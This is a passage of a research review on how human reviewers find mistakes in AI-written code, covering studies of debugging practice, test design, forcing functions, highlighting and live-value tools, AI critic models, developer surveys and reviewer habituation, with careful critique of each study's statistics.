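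Most of these studies test whether people understand a subject better or make fewer mistakes themselves, but a reviewer has to find someone else's mistakes. Knowing why a mistake is wrong should help with both, though a reviewer must first suspect it. Dickey and colleagues' students had to explain the errors they found, but this didn't improve their exam results. One possible reason is that each grading exercise gave them a single ChatGPT solution, with no correct one for comparison.

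### Practice at finding the cause of a bug

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?*, built a system called HypoCompass that has students practise forming hypotheses about bugs. The student plays a teaching assistant, and a language model plays several beginners who need help. With the shipping function, an exercise might go like this:

1. The student writes tests and sorts them into categories, such as orders below, at and above 50 euros.
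2. A simulated beginner presents a faulty program.
3. The student picks or writes a test that the program fails.
4. The student chooses an explanation from a list, such as "it charges for shipping on orders of exactly 50 euros" or "it leaves out the last price".
5. If the explanation is right, the model corrects that bug and highlights the change. If it is wrong, the simulated beginner points out how the program's behaviour contradicts it.

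In a study lasting about an hour, nineteen novices worked through two problems with three faulty programs each, and took a test before and after. Their scores rose by 11.7% (p = 0.033) and they finished 13.6% faster. Scores rose more on questions about explaining a failure (15.8%) than on questions about choosing good tests (6.1%).

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from having taken a similar test an hour earlier. One of the two practice problems was also the problem used in the first test. But the researchers varied which of the two tests came first, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the improvement.

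People wrote the bugs in both tests, so the gain wasn't shown on mistakes that models make. GPT-3.5 wrote the practice programs, but Ma and colleagues had told it to make mistakes like a novice's. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Denny and colleagues, 2024) found that models without further guidance invent many errors that real students are unlikely to make, although the mix becomes realistic when the prompt describes common errors and how often they occur. Practice bugs like these may therefore resemble neither students' mistakes nor the ones a coding agent makes when it misreads a request. Still, it is encouraging that students improved on bugs from a different source, because this suggests they learned something more general than how to recognise GPT-3.5's bugs.

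HypoCompass also lets students choose an explanation instead of writing one, which is easier to mark but probably less effective if the research on self-explanation is right.

Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025), in *Context-Specific Instruction*, included an untrained group and tested students again after a break. Their 44 undergraduates looked for bugs in C# programs from GitHub, most a few hundred lines long. Each program had one seeded bug that produced wrong output without a crash. In every session, students searched a practice program, then learned where its bug was, and then searched a different program without help. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact faulty statement.

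The four groups differed in the instructions they got with the practice program:

- no instructions
- general advice, such as to get an overview of the code first
- detailed steps that would apply to any program
- the same steps filled in for the program at hand, such as to start from the `Main` method on line 7 and see how the program builds its graph

All groups began with 30% to 40% correct. After one practice task, students with the filled-in steps got 80% right on the new program, compared with 20% to 44% in the other groups. They still got 80% right after four weekly sessions and a three-week break, while students without instructions got 38%.

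These differences are large, but the groups were tiny. The last two percentages would fit eight of ten students and three of eight. That difference could be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The evidence for an effect is better in the earlier sessions, where a few differences remained significant after the correction.

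The group without instructions is interesting in its own right. Its members practised just as often and found out where each practice bug was, but they didn't reliably improve. For beginners, practice and feedback may not be enough unless someone also shows them how to read a program. This fits the proposal to train inspectors in program comprehension, and it is a reason to doubt that feedback alone would explain much of the improvement in Dissanayake and colleagues' second round. (Their participants were mostly more skilled, however, and the tasks were shorter.)

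Zhang and colleagues' students had to find new bugs in new code weeks later, without the instructions, which is close to what a test of a learnable skill requires. But people, not AI, had written the programs, and the students knew that each one contained a bug, as did the students in the Auckland lab.

### Writing tests that expose mistakes

A reviewer who doesn't know whether the code is wrong can look for an input that breaks it, as students did with *BugSpotter*. The students had to supply the input, the program's wrong output and the correct output.

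One exercise asks for the sum of the positive numbers in a list, but the program adds up the negative ones. For the numbers 1, −2 and 3, it returns −2 instead of 4. Almost any list exposes this bug. A harder exercise asks for the average of rainfall readings. The program should ignore negative readings, which are errors, and print "no rain" if no valid readings remain. With readings of 1, 2 and 3 it correctly prints 2.00, but it divides by zero when there are no valid readings because it doesn't check for that case. A student has to think of that case to solve the exercise.

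In a C course with 741 students, 67.2% solved the exercises on the sum problem when a model had written the bugs. The corresponding figures for the other two problems, one of which was the rainfall average, were 40.5% and 39.2%. Most students therefore failed on the harder problems, even though they knew there was a bug. Some may have found an input that revealed the bug but miscalculated one of the outputs.

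The exercises used AI-written code, but the researchers measured only how difficult they were, not whether students learned anything from them.

A test input that exposes a mistake is useful only to someone who can interpret the result. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), a model gave beginners test cases for their own faulty programs. About two thirds of these tests exposed a real mistake. Students who got such a test wrote more correct programs than those who got a misleading or useless one, but they didn't need fewer further attempts. The researchers suspect that beginners struggle to use a counterexample even when they are given one. A course in test design may therefore have to teach debugging too.

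Textbooks on testing describe two techniques that would expose the mistake in the shipping function. Equivalence partitioning means dividing the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and testing each group. Boundary value analysis means testing at and next to the edges of those groups, which here includes an order of exactly 50 euros.

In *An Experience Report on Introducing Explicit Strategies into Testing Checklists*, Bai, Sthapit and colleagues (2023) turned these techniques into step-by-step instructions for a Java course with about 190 students. In one lab, teams wrote and tested a program that recognises valid course names, which begin with one to four letters followed by three digits. The checklist called for tests with the smallest allowed number of letters, the largest, a number in between, and numbers just outside the range. Half of the lab sections got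 checklists for three labs, and the other half got them for the next three.

Offering teams a checklist made practically no difference to the quality of their tests. The researchers measured quality with a tool that makes many small changes to a program and counts how many the tests catch. With a checklist, teams' tests caught 47.9% of these artificial bugs in the first period and 46.1% in the second, compared with 47.3% and 46.3% without one.

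Bai and colleagues are more positive because the teams that consulted the checklist wrote tests that ran more of their code. But the teams that chose to use it may have been more careful anyway, and running more code doesn't guarantee finding more faults, as Basili and Selby's testers showed. However, students said in about half of the survey responses that they hadn't used the checklist, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if a teacher taught the method and required everyone to practise it. The students were also testing code that they or their teammates had written, which they already understood.

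The study does show that students have a lot of room to improve. Students who had learned about testing for more than a semester, and whose tests had to run at least 80% of the statements in their code, still missed more than half of the artificial bugs.

Better test design doesn't protect against a misread requirement. *Your Test Cases Are Lying to You* (2026) describes students whose programs passed their own tests but failed the teacher's, because they had based both their programs and their tests on the same misunderstanding of the specification. Reviewers of AI-written code have an advantage, since the model wrote the program and they can write the tests. If they work out the expected results from the requirement before they read the code, they are less likely to copy the model's mistake. They will still miss it if they misread the requirement in the same way, such as by reading "50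 euros or more" as "more than 50 euros".

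## Checklists, prompts and tools used during the review

A teacher can tell students to work out the expected result before they read the code, but some will forget. A review tool could refuse to show them the code until they have done so. This would be a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies in which such measures improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors of judgment did. If code review works the same way, employers might gain more from adding these measures to reviews than from training their developers.

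Checklists are the simplest review aid, but in Braz and colleagues' experiment, adding one helped little beyond telling reviewers to look for security flaws. Newer aids delay the AI's advice, give the reviewer a task, mark doubtful code, show what the program computes, or supply a finished review.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions on 199 people recruited online, with questions about meals instead of code. For each question, participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement that tasted similar but had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended an answer to each question, but a quarter of its recommendations were wrong because it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

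Some participants saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, or had to click a button to see the recommendation, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Recommendation shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
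| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging by the averages, they picked the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions, compared with 72% for people who saw the recommendation immediately.

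With forcing functions, people rejected 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations instead of 36%, while their rejections of correct ones rose only from about 28% to 33%, so they don't seem to have just become more suspicious. But the AI was right three times out of four, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Forcing functions would be more useful in code review if a missed defect does more harm than a needless check.

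The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over simply waiting. When people liked and trusted the system more, they also tended to do worse on questions the AI got wrong. This is a problem for companies that choose tools by asking developers what they like.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing functions helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others. A completely correct answer required picking both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. On questions where the AI was wrong, the share of these answers rose from 2% to 11% for people who enjoy such work and from 3% to 6% for the rest. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove, so the difference may not be very general.

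Nobody took a later test without the forcing functions, so the experiment can't show whether people learned to think first. It is also unclear how to adapt the method to code. A developer can't write their own version of a 600-line change before looking at the agent's, but they could write down what the shipping function should charge for orders of 49, 50 and 51 euros. In Amburi and colleagues' vulnerability exercises, developers likewise answered before they saw any advice.

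*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies forcing functions outside programming, to the plans an AI makes for a writing task. It cites earlier evidence that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

### Making students work for the code

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, took the aid away before they tested people. They recruited 82 students from a data structures course and had them solve four programming tasks with AI-written code. One group got the code and an explanation straight away. Each of the other seven groups had to complete an exercise with the code before using it, such as:

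- putting scrambled lines in order
- predicting the value of a variable at important points
- saying what the next step should be before the tool revealed that line
- finding and fixing three or four errors that the model had inserted

Afterwards, everyone wrote two similar programs without AI. Students who had received the code straight away scored 31.5% on average, and those who had worked out each next step scored 58.3%. The difference was large but not statistically significant, and each group had only 10 or 11 students.

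Kazemitabaar and colleagues then improved two of the exercises and had 42 other students try both, as well as plain code with an explanation. Students scored 64% after predicting values, 58% after receiving plain code and 55% after working out each step, which had previously come first. These differences weren't significant either. Students took an average of 14 minutes per task when working out each step, compared with 8 minutes with plain code.

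The researchers still recommend working out each step, mainly because students' confidence then matched their later scores better. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for plain code, and only the first was statistically significant (p = 0.017). But the researchers appear to have counted two scores from each student as if they came from different people. With 42 independent scores, the p-value would be about 0.10, and the gap between the two correlations could easily be chance.

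The exercise with inserted errors is the closest to code review, and students found it significantly more frustrating than plain code. Six of the 11 said the errors confused them, and one complained that the hints had turned into corrections. The final test required students to write code, so it didn't measure whether this group had become better at finding mistakes.

### Highlighting doubtful code

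A tool could highlight the parts of the code most likely to be wrong. It could choose them using the probability that the model gave each word or symbol when it wrote the code, though a low probability doesn't necessarily mean a mistake. In the shipping function, the model might have split the probability between the names `total` and `amount`, which are equally good, and given the wrong `>` a probability close to 1.

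In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of highlighting code that might need correcting. They first asked a few programmers to correct three faulty programs by Codex, an early OpenAI model, and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. Thirty other programmers, all employees of a large technology company, then corrected the same programs. Each worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights based on the model's probabilities, and one with highlights based on the earlier corrections. They had up to ten minutes per program and could run a set of tests.

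| | No highlights | Model's probabilities | Earlier corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Highlights based on the model's probabilities did not improve speed or the number of tests passed. People were significantly faster with highlights based on earlier corrections than with those based on probabilities, but the advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant. Most people ran out of time except when they had the correction-based highlights, so the time limit probably hid part of the benefit.

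The highlighting test by Vasconcelos and colleagues was close to a best case, because the better highlights were based on corrections people had already made to the same code. A real tool would have to predict corrections to code that nobody has reviewed. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of programmers' edits.

Even good highlights could make people stop checking too early. One program converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a zero to the result. The better highlights marked only that zero. Removing it made the program pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with these highlights submitted the program with that remaining mistake, as did two of the 11 without highlights. Those with highlights submitted it slightly sooner, after 6.8 minutes rather than 7.5. These groups are too small to show that people trusted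 the highlights too much, but the example illustrates how that could happen.

Every program was faulty, so the study couldn't measure false alarms, and it didn't test whether people later noticed similar mistakes without highlights.

### Showing the program's values

Running code is often more informative than reading it, but it takes effort. A live programming tool removes most of that effort by showing the value of each variable next to the code and updating it after every edit. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues gave such a tool to eight people, mostly students, while nine others had to run the code themselves.

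In one task, participants needed a program that would find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. An AI model offered five solutions, all wrong. In the other task, which involved calculating statistics from a table about dogs, two of the five solutions were correct.

Three people without live values accepted a wrong solution to the letter task because they didn't notice that it handled ties incorrectly. One of them had relied on a comment that described the correct rule, but the code below it didn't follow that rule. Three people without live values also ran out of time on the other task before they could decide which solutions were right. Nobody with live values failed in either way, and five of those eight people noticed the tie problem because the display showed two pairs with the same count.

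Ferdowsi and colleagues found no significant difference on either task (p = 0.206 for each). They report that five of the nine people without live values failed at least one task, compared with none of the eight who had them, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. This comparison is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because it combines two kinds of failure and was chosen after the results were known. A larger experiment would be worthwhile.

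The tool made it easier to interpret an input that exposed the bug, but the researchers had already supplied that input, which contained a tie. With orders of 30 and 70 euros, a live display of the shipping function would show only correct charges, so the reviewer would still have to think of trying exactly 50. Live values may therefore help most with recognising a defect from evidence the reviewer already has, which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants sometimes failed to do. Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't test anyone afterwards with the display turned off.

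### Starting from an AI-written review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a reviewer starts with a finished AI review. The 29 developers who took part had an average of 11 years of programming experience. All but one were working professionally, and that one had done so before entering a graduate program.

The researchers used six small programs, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list, each in Java and Python versions. They inserted 48 issues into the 12 versions. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional mistakes. For example, one function converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. A test with a number below 8 would miss this mistake, because such numbers are written the same way in both bases.

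Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions. In one condition, they had only the code. In another, they also got a review that GPT-4 had written, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the last, they got a review that identified every inserted issue. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told participants that it was automatic, so as to imitate a much better future tool. There were 24 reviews in each condition:

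| | Code only | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted issues found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review led developers to report more issues, but not more of those inserted into the code. The review missed the base 16 mistake. Two developers who did not take part in the experiment rated the inserted issues as more serious than the extra ones GPT-4 had raised, but their ratings agreed only weakly, so the ranking is uncertain.

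The lack of improvement is surprising, because GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the inserted issues on average. If developers had kept those and found half of the rest, as they did when they had only the code, they would have reached about 71%. They found about 50%, so they added very little to GPT-4's reviews. Some of the remaining issues may have been harder to find, but developers also seem to have searched less on their own when they had the comments. They mostly looked at the places GPT-4 had pointed to, while those with only the code commented on a wider range of lines.

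Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average. That would be over-trust if many were wrong, but the researchers didn't separately check how many were valid. The near-perfect result with the complete review is also hard to interpret because every inserted issue it listed was real, so someone who accepted everything without reading the code would have done just as well. Adding a few false comments to that review would have shown whether developers could tell real issues from false ones.

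Neither kind of review saved time. Average times were higher with a supplied review, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Developers had to read each comment and compare it with the code, even when the comment was right. The differences in confidence weren't significant either.

With only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit. The data are compatible with GPT-4's review having halved or doubled the odds of finding an inserted issue. GPT-4 is also old, and a current model would probably catch more. But even with a better model, reviewers who focus on the places it points to can overlook the issues it misses.

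Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers see the AI review only after writing their own. Buçinca and colleagues tested essentially the same design, in which people answer before seeing the AI's answer. This should keep developers searching the code as widely as they do without an AI review, though it would take longer, and Tufano and colleagues' experiment did not test it.

Supplied comments can help reviewers find bugs, though they can also narrow the search in a harmful way. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 practitioners and students reviewed code with or without earlier comments. The comments helped people find certain kinds of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. The order of the files can also direct attention. Tufano and colleagues cite another experiment, by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 people reviewed changes to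 several files and were more likely to find bugs in the files shown first.

### Models that criticise code

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported a more favourable result. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. It was meant to help the people who rate answers during RLHF, the kind of training that Wen and colleagues studied. The paper reported that people with help from CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, compared with about 50% if the help had made no difference.

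In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), critic models caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer that didn't exist. In these pairs, the model did most of the detecting and the person mostly removed false alarms.

This fits the experiment with 29 developers better than the headline results suggest. In both studies, people who started from a model's comments found few other problems themselves. OpenAI's contractors did better with help largely because the critic model was good at finding bugs. It was trained specifically to find them, whereas Tufano and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a detailed review.

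Both results are now dated, and much of the recent research tests AI reviewers without human participants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test in which four AI tools, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reviewed five Python functions with one planted bug each. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. In an earlier round, Claude gave five reviews of a function that used the wrong method for interpolating interest rates. Each time, it raised an unrelated point about sorting and declared the implementation correct. Five functions are far too few to estimate how good current models are, but any of those five reviews would have directed a human reviewer to sorting instead of the bug.

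Large collections of real reviews don't yet fill the gap. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examines AI tools' reviews of changes made by coding agents, but its researchers had no validated measure of whether the comments were correct or useful, and couldn't tell which changes a person had also reviewed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled studies of reviewers' automation bias, calibration and skill development as future work, and raises the question of which kinds of evidence improve a review.

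### The JetBrains framework

In October 2026, JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, published a design for reviewing large AI-written changes. *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* argues that ordinary review tools show what changed but not which parts to trust. A developer who knows a colleague can guess where that colleague was careless, or ask. Every line from a model seems equally confident, so the developer has to read all of it with equal care.

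The underlying study is *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) by Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, from Lund University and JetBrains. They use "trust calibration" for the ability to spend effort where the risk is greatest, which is different from having confidence that matches one's accuracy. Their design leads the reviewer through three levels:

| Level | What the reviewer sees | What it should help with |
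|---|---|---|
| Overview | Diagrams of the change and a guided explanation of the model's choices | Understanding the change as a whole |
| Files | Risk ratings, and red, yellow or green lights from a second AI model that acts as a judge | Choosing what to read closely |
| Snippets | The change split into the smallest pieces that work on their own, linked to the request | Checking one idea at a time |

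The file level also includes a "security cage", which limits what the agent can do on the developer's computer.

In a workshop, seventeen developers helped identify the problems, and seven of them returned to sketch solutions. The researchers then built a partly interactive prototype and showed an animated demonstration to survey respondents. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that a language model seemed to have written. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 72% said they would use such a tool and 63% thought it would help them make better decisions about merging code. About a third had taken part in the earlier workshops, so they may have been keener on the design than other developers.

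Nobody in the study used the tool to review code. The survey measured what people expected of the tool based on a video, and Heander and colleagues rightly describe the results as directional. We don't know whether the design helps reviewers find more defects, or whether they would keep any improvement without the tool.

The tool's risk ratings treat code as riskier if developers have rarely changed it. That may help protect old, important code, but a wrong boundary in a frequently edited shipping function would get a low rating. The AI judge could also steer reviewers' attention as GPT-4's reviews did, and a green light on a faulty file might be worse than no light. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge has the same weaknesses as the model it judges, and want the tool to present its verdicts as uncertain.

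The most common problems in the first workshop were broken code and code that didn't match the developer's intent. The researchers decided these were better addressed while the model writes the code, so they concentrated on trust. That reasonably limits the project, but these are also the mistakes a reviewer most needs to catch. Splitting a change into small pieces linked to the request seems the most promising feature for catching them, because it puts the requirement next to the code. Survey respondents also rated that level highest. An experiment could test this by giving developers agent-written changes, some with silent defects, and comparing this view with an ordinary one.

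### When the aid is gone

An aid can help reviewers find more mistakes without making them more skilled. Of the studies above, only the one by Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested people after removing the aid, and it tested how well they wrote code a short time later. The other studies don't show whether people would have found more mistakes the next day with an ordinary editor.

Suppose a group of developers flags 40% of faulty changes, then 60% after a month of using a new aid, with no increase in false alarms. If they still flag 60% of faulty changes in a fresh set with the aid turned off, they have probably learned to do what the aid helped them do. They might instead fall below 40% if the aid did so much of the searching that they got out of practice.

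What reviewers learn from an aid probably depends on how much it leaves them to do. With a comment such as "orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free", they only have to confirm the problem. If they must instead enter the expected charge at 49, 50 and 51 euros, they have to do the reasoning themselves, which could become a habit. But they might also learn to fill in the boxes without thinking, like the students in Berlin who opened every reading and took nothing in.

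A code review aid will miss some defects, and the reviewer has to find those without its help. An employer therefore has reason to care whether the aid teaches reviewers to find defects themselves, even if it is always available. A fair test should include defects that the aid misses while it is switched on, as well as a later review without it.

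## What surveys and observation of working developers show

The experiments with and without review aids mostly gave people prepared code for an hour or two. Surveys, interviews and project histories show what developers do in ordinary work, where they decide for themselves how closely to read. But nobody has a full list of the faulty changes in that work, so these sources can't be used to calculate a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or d′.

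### How closely developers say they read

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. Of these, 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 78.5% said this had happened more than once or twice. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running the code. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. The most common check was to run the code and look at the output (73.3%). Far fewer used unit tests (26.7%) or asked a colleague to review the code (20.7%).

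*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code, though not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

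CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The company benefits if employers think their human reviewers can't cope, so the choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The 26% figure is also hard to interpret, because a developer who is less than very confident may be well calibrated.

### Why careful readers report fewer bugs

In the Bangladeshi survey, developers who said they read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (ρ = −.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation is fairly strong, but for several reasons it doesn't show that employers should teach careful reading.

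Each person gave both answers in the same questionnaire, so someone who thinks of themselves as careful may describe both their reading and their record accordingly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* warns that general conscientiousness could explain part of the link. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as generally thorough didn't spend longer or run more tests than others, which is a reason to doubt comparisons between people based on such ratings.

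Careful readers also tend to be more experienced. About half of developers with eight or more years of experience said they read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. The experienced developers may accept fewer bugs because they know more or give the model better instructions.

Finally, the survey counted the bugs developers accepted but not the code they rejected. A developer who rejected half of all changes at random would accept about half as many bugs as one who approved everything, but would be no better at telling faulty code from correct code.

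The correlation could also understate the value of careful reading, because developers who have had bad experiences may read more carefully afterwards. But even if careful reading prevents bugs, a course might not get developers to keep doing it, and those who don't know enough to recognise a mistake might read every line and still miss it.

### What observers saw

Besides running the Bangladeshi survey, the researchers watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools. Midway through, they asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while some of the others couldn't find it. How quickly people responded depended on what they had written or deliberately read, not on seniority.

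Two developers had typed hardly any of their code but were just as fast. Their teams used shared instruction files that made the agent follow a structure they already knew. A familiar structure might make review easier without training in detecting mistakes, though finding the right file is only a first step towards finding a mistake. Another developer noticed that the agent's reasoning had gone wrong and stopped the agent, but couldn't find a small bug in the finished code.

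Some developers accept code they doubt. One said that rejecting the agent's output would waste the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) already spent on it, and planned to fix any bugs later. Training in detection would do little for this developer, who was already suspicious of the code.

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tried to count poor decisions of this kind. They watched seven students and seven professionals think aloud while working on their own projects for an hour, and divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or copying a suggestion. They labelled an action as biased if what the developer did and said fitted one of 15 categories, which they had drawn up with a cognitive psychologist from a list of 239 known biases. They counted an action as reversed if the developer later undid,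 redid or discarded it.

By this method, 48.8% of all actions were biased, including 56.4% of those that involved a language model. (The paper's abstract says that interactions with the model accounted for 56.4% of the biased actions, but its own counts give 46.4%.) The paper's figures also make it possible to compare how often developers reversed different kinds of action:

| Kind of action | Number | Later reversed |
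|---|---|---|
| With a model, labelled biased | 456 | 29.8% |
| With a model, not labelled biased | 352 | 29.0% |
| Without a model | 1,205 | 22.2% |

Developers reversed biased and unbiased interactions with the model about equally often within the hour, but one category of bias stood out. They reversed 43.4% of the interactions that showed fixation, which means sticking to an initial assumption despite evidence against it. One participant kept copying the same code and blaming the programming environment before she realised that the file path was wrong.

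Developers reversed only about 22% of actions in the category closest to automation bias, a preference for the model's suggestions because they come from a machine. Most of those suggestions may have been good, or developers may not have noticed the bad ones. If a developer accepted a defect without noticing it, that action would count as one that didn't need reversing. Zhou and colleagues therefore call reversals a lower bound on the harm.

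The 48.8% isn't an error rate either, because someone who accepts a correct suggestion without thinking may be biased but has made no mistake. The researchers labelled both biases and reversals from the same recordings, so knowing how an action turned out may have affected whether they labelled it biased.

### Shortcuts for checking an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They gave it standing instructions, limited what it could do, worked out a plan with it and split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent work, and mostly reviewed the result afterwards.

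How closely they reviewed depended on what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. That seems sensible, but Dhanorkar and colleagues also found four shortcuts that can fail when the code matters:

- reading the agent's plan and assuming that the code follows it
- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct
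- glancing over the code, the agent's summary or its stated reasoning for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the language, library or subject is unfamiliar

Developers can read an agent's plan to check whether it misread the request, but the code may not match the plan. The plan for the shipping function might correctly say that orders of 50 euros or more ship free, while the code uses `>` instead of `>=`. Passing tests are weak evidence if the agent wrote them, since the agents in Wang and colleagues' study passed hidden tests hardly more often when their own tests had passed. Several of the interviewed developers recognised that relying on passing tests is only as good as the tests.

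The last shortcut is the hardest to fix by telling people to be careful. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line "and they looked legit", so he would have counted as a careful reader in the Bangladeshi survey. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistake, but many of the agents that had to find the smallest enclosing circle made the same one.

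Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can check. This is fair, but developers who use the same shortcut may need different things. A developer who skims for lack of time needs fewer or smaller changes to review, while the one who was new to Go needed to learn the language. The interviews can't show how common each shortcut is, and agents have improved a lot since the summer of 2025.

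### The causes that practitioners propose

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a collection of blog posts and Reddit discussions about code review. The researchers used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 documents, then used those claims to build a diagram of 26 factors and 67 causal links between them. They present the diagram as a theory to test. The documents record what practitioners argue, some may be AI-written, and some come from companies that sell review tools.

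When practitioners explain why AI-written code is hard to review well, they most often start with its volume. Agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers skim, get tired and lose the motivation to do the job well. A second explanation is that polished code makes reviewers less careful. A third is that nobody can explain why the code was written the way it was, so the reviewer has to work out the intent before judging whether the code meets it.

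Fading skill is the explanation most relevant to training. Developers who write less code may lose the coding skill that review depends on. One practitioner asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Shallow reviews would then worsen the loss, because reviewers learn less from the code they read and authors get less useful feedback. But other practitioners believe that reviewing AI-written code makes them better at spotting subtle bugs. In the Bangladeshi survey, 28.4% felt that their skills were eroding. Experiments have shown that people can learn less when AI does the work, but not that experienced developers lose the ability to review.

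Practitioners also say that sceptical reviewers read more closely and find more mistakes, but work more slowly. That is plausible, but it may reflect a greater readiness to flag code as much as a gain in skill. If the main problem is the volume of code to review, training would achieve little unless developers also got time to apply it.

GitHub records give some support to the idea that reviewers tire or get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, while the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise.

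Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains why reviewers came to approve more of the agents' changes and comment less, but they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, this shift would be reasonable. The data can't show whether reviewers became worse at telling good changes from bad, but they do give a reason to doubt that practice alone makes reviewers stricter.

Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend in their GitHub data. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Both findings can be true, because more changes may get a review while each reviewer becomes more lenient. The findings also cover mostly different months.

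### Faults that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for faults that remain after AI-written code enters a project. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after 302,579 commits (saved changes) by five AI tools, then checked whether each new problem was still in the project's latest version. They found 484,366 new problems. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain, 6.0% were correctness problems, and 4.7% were security problems.

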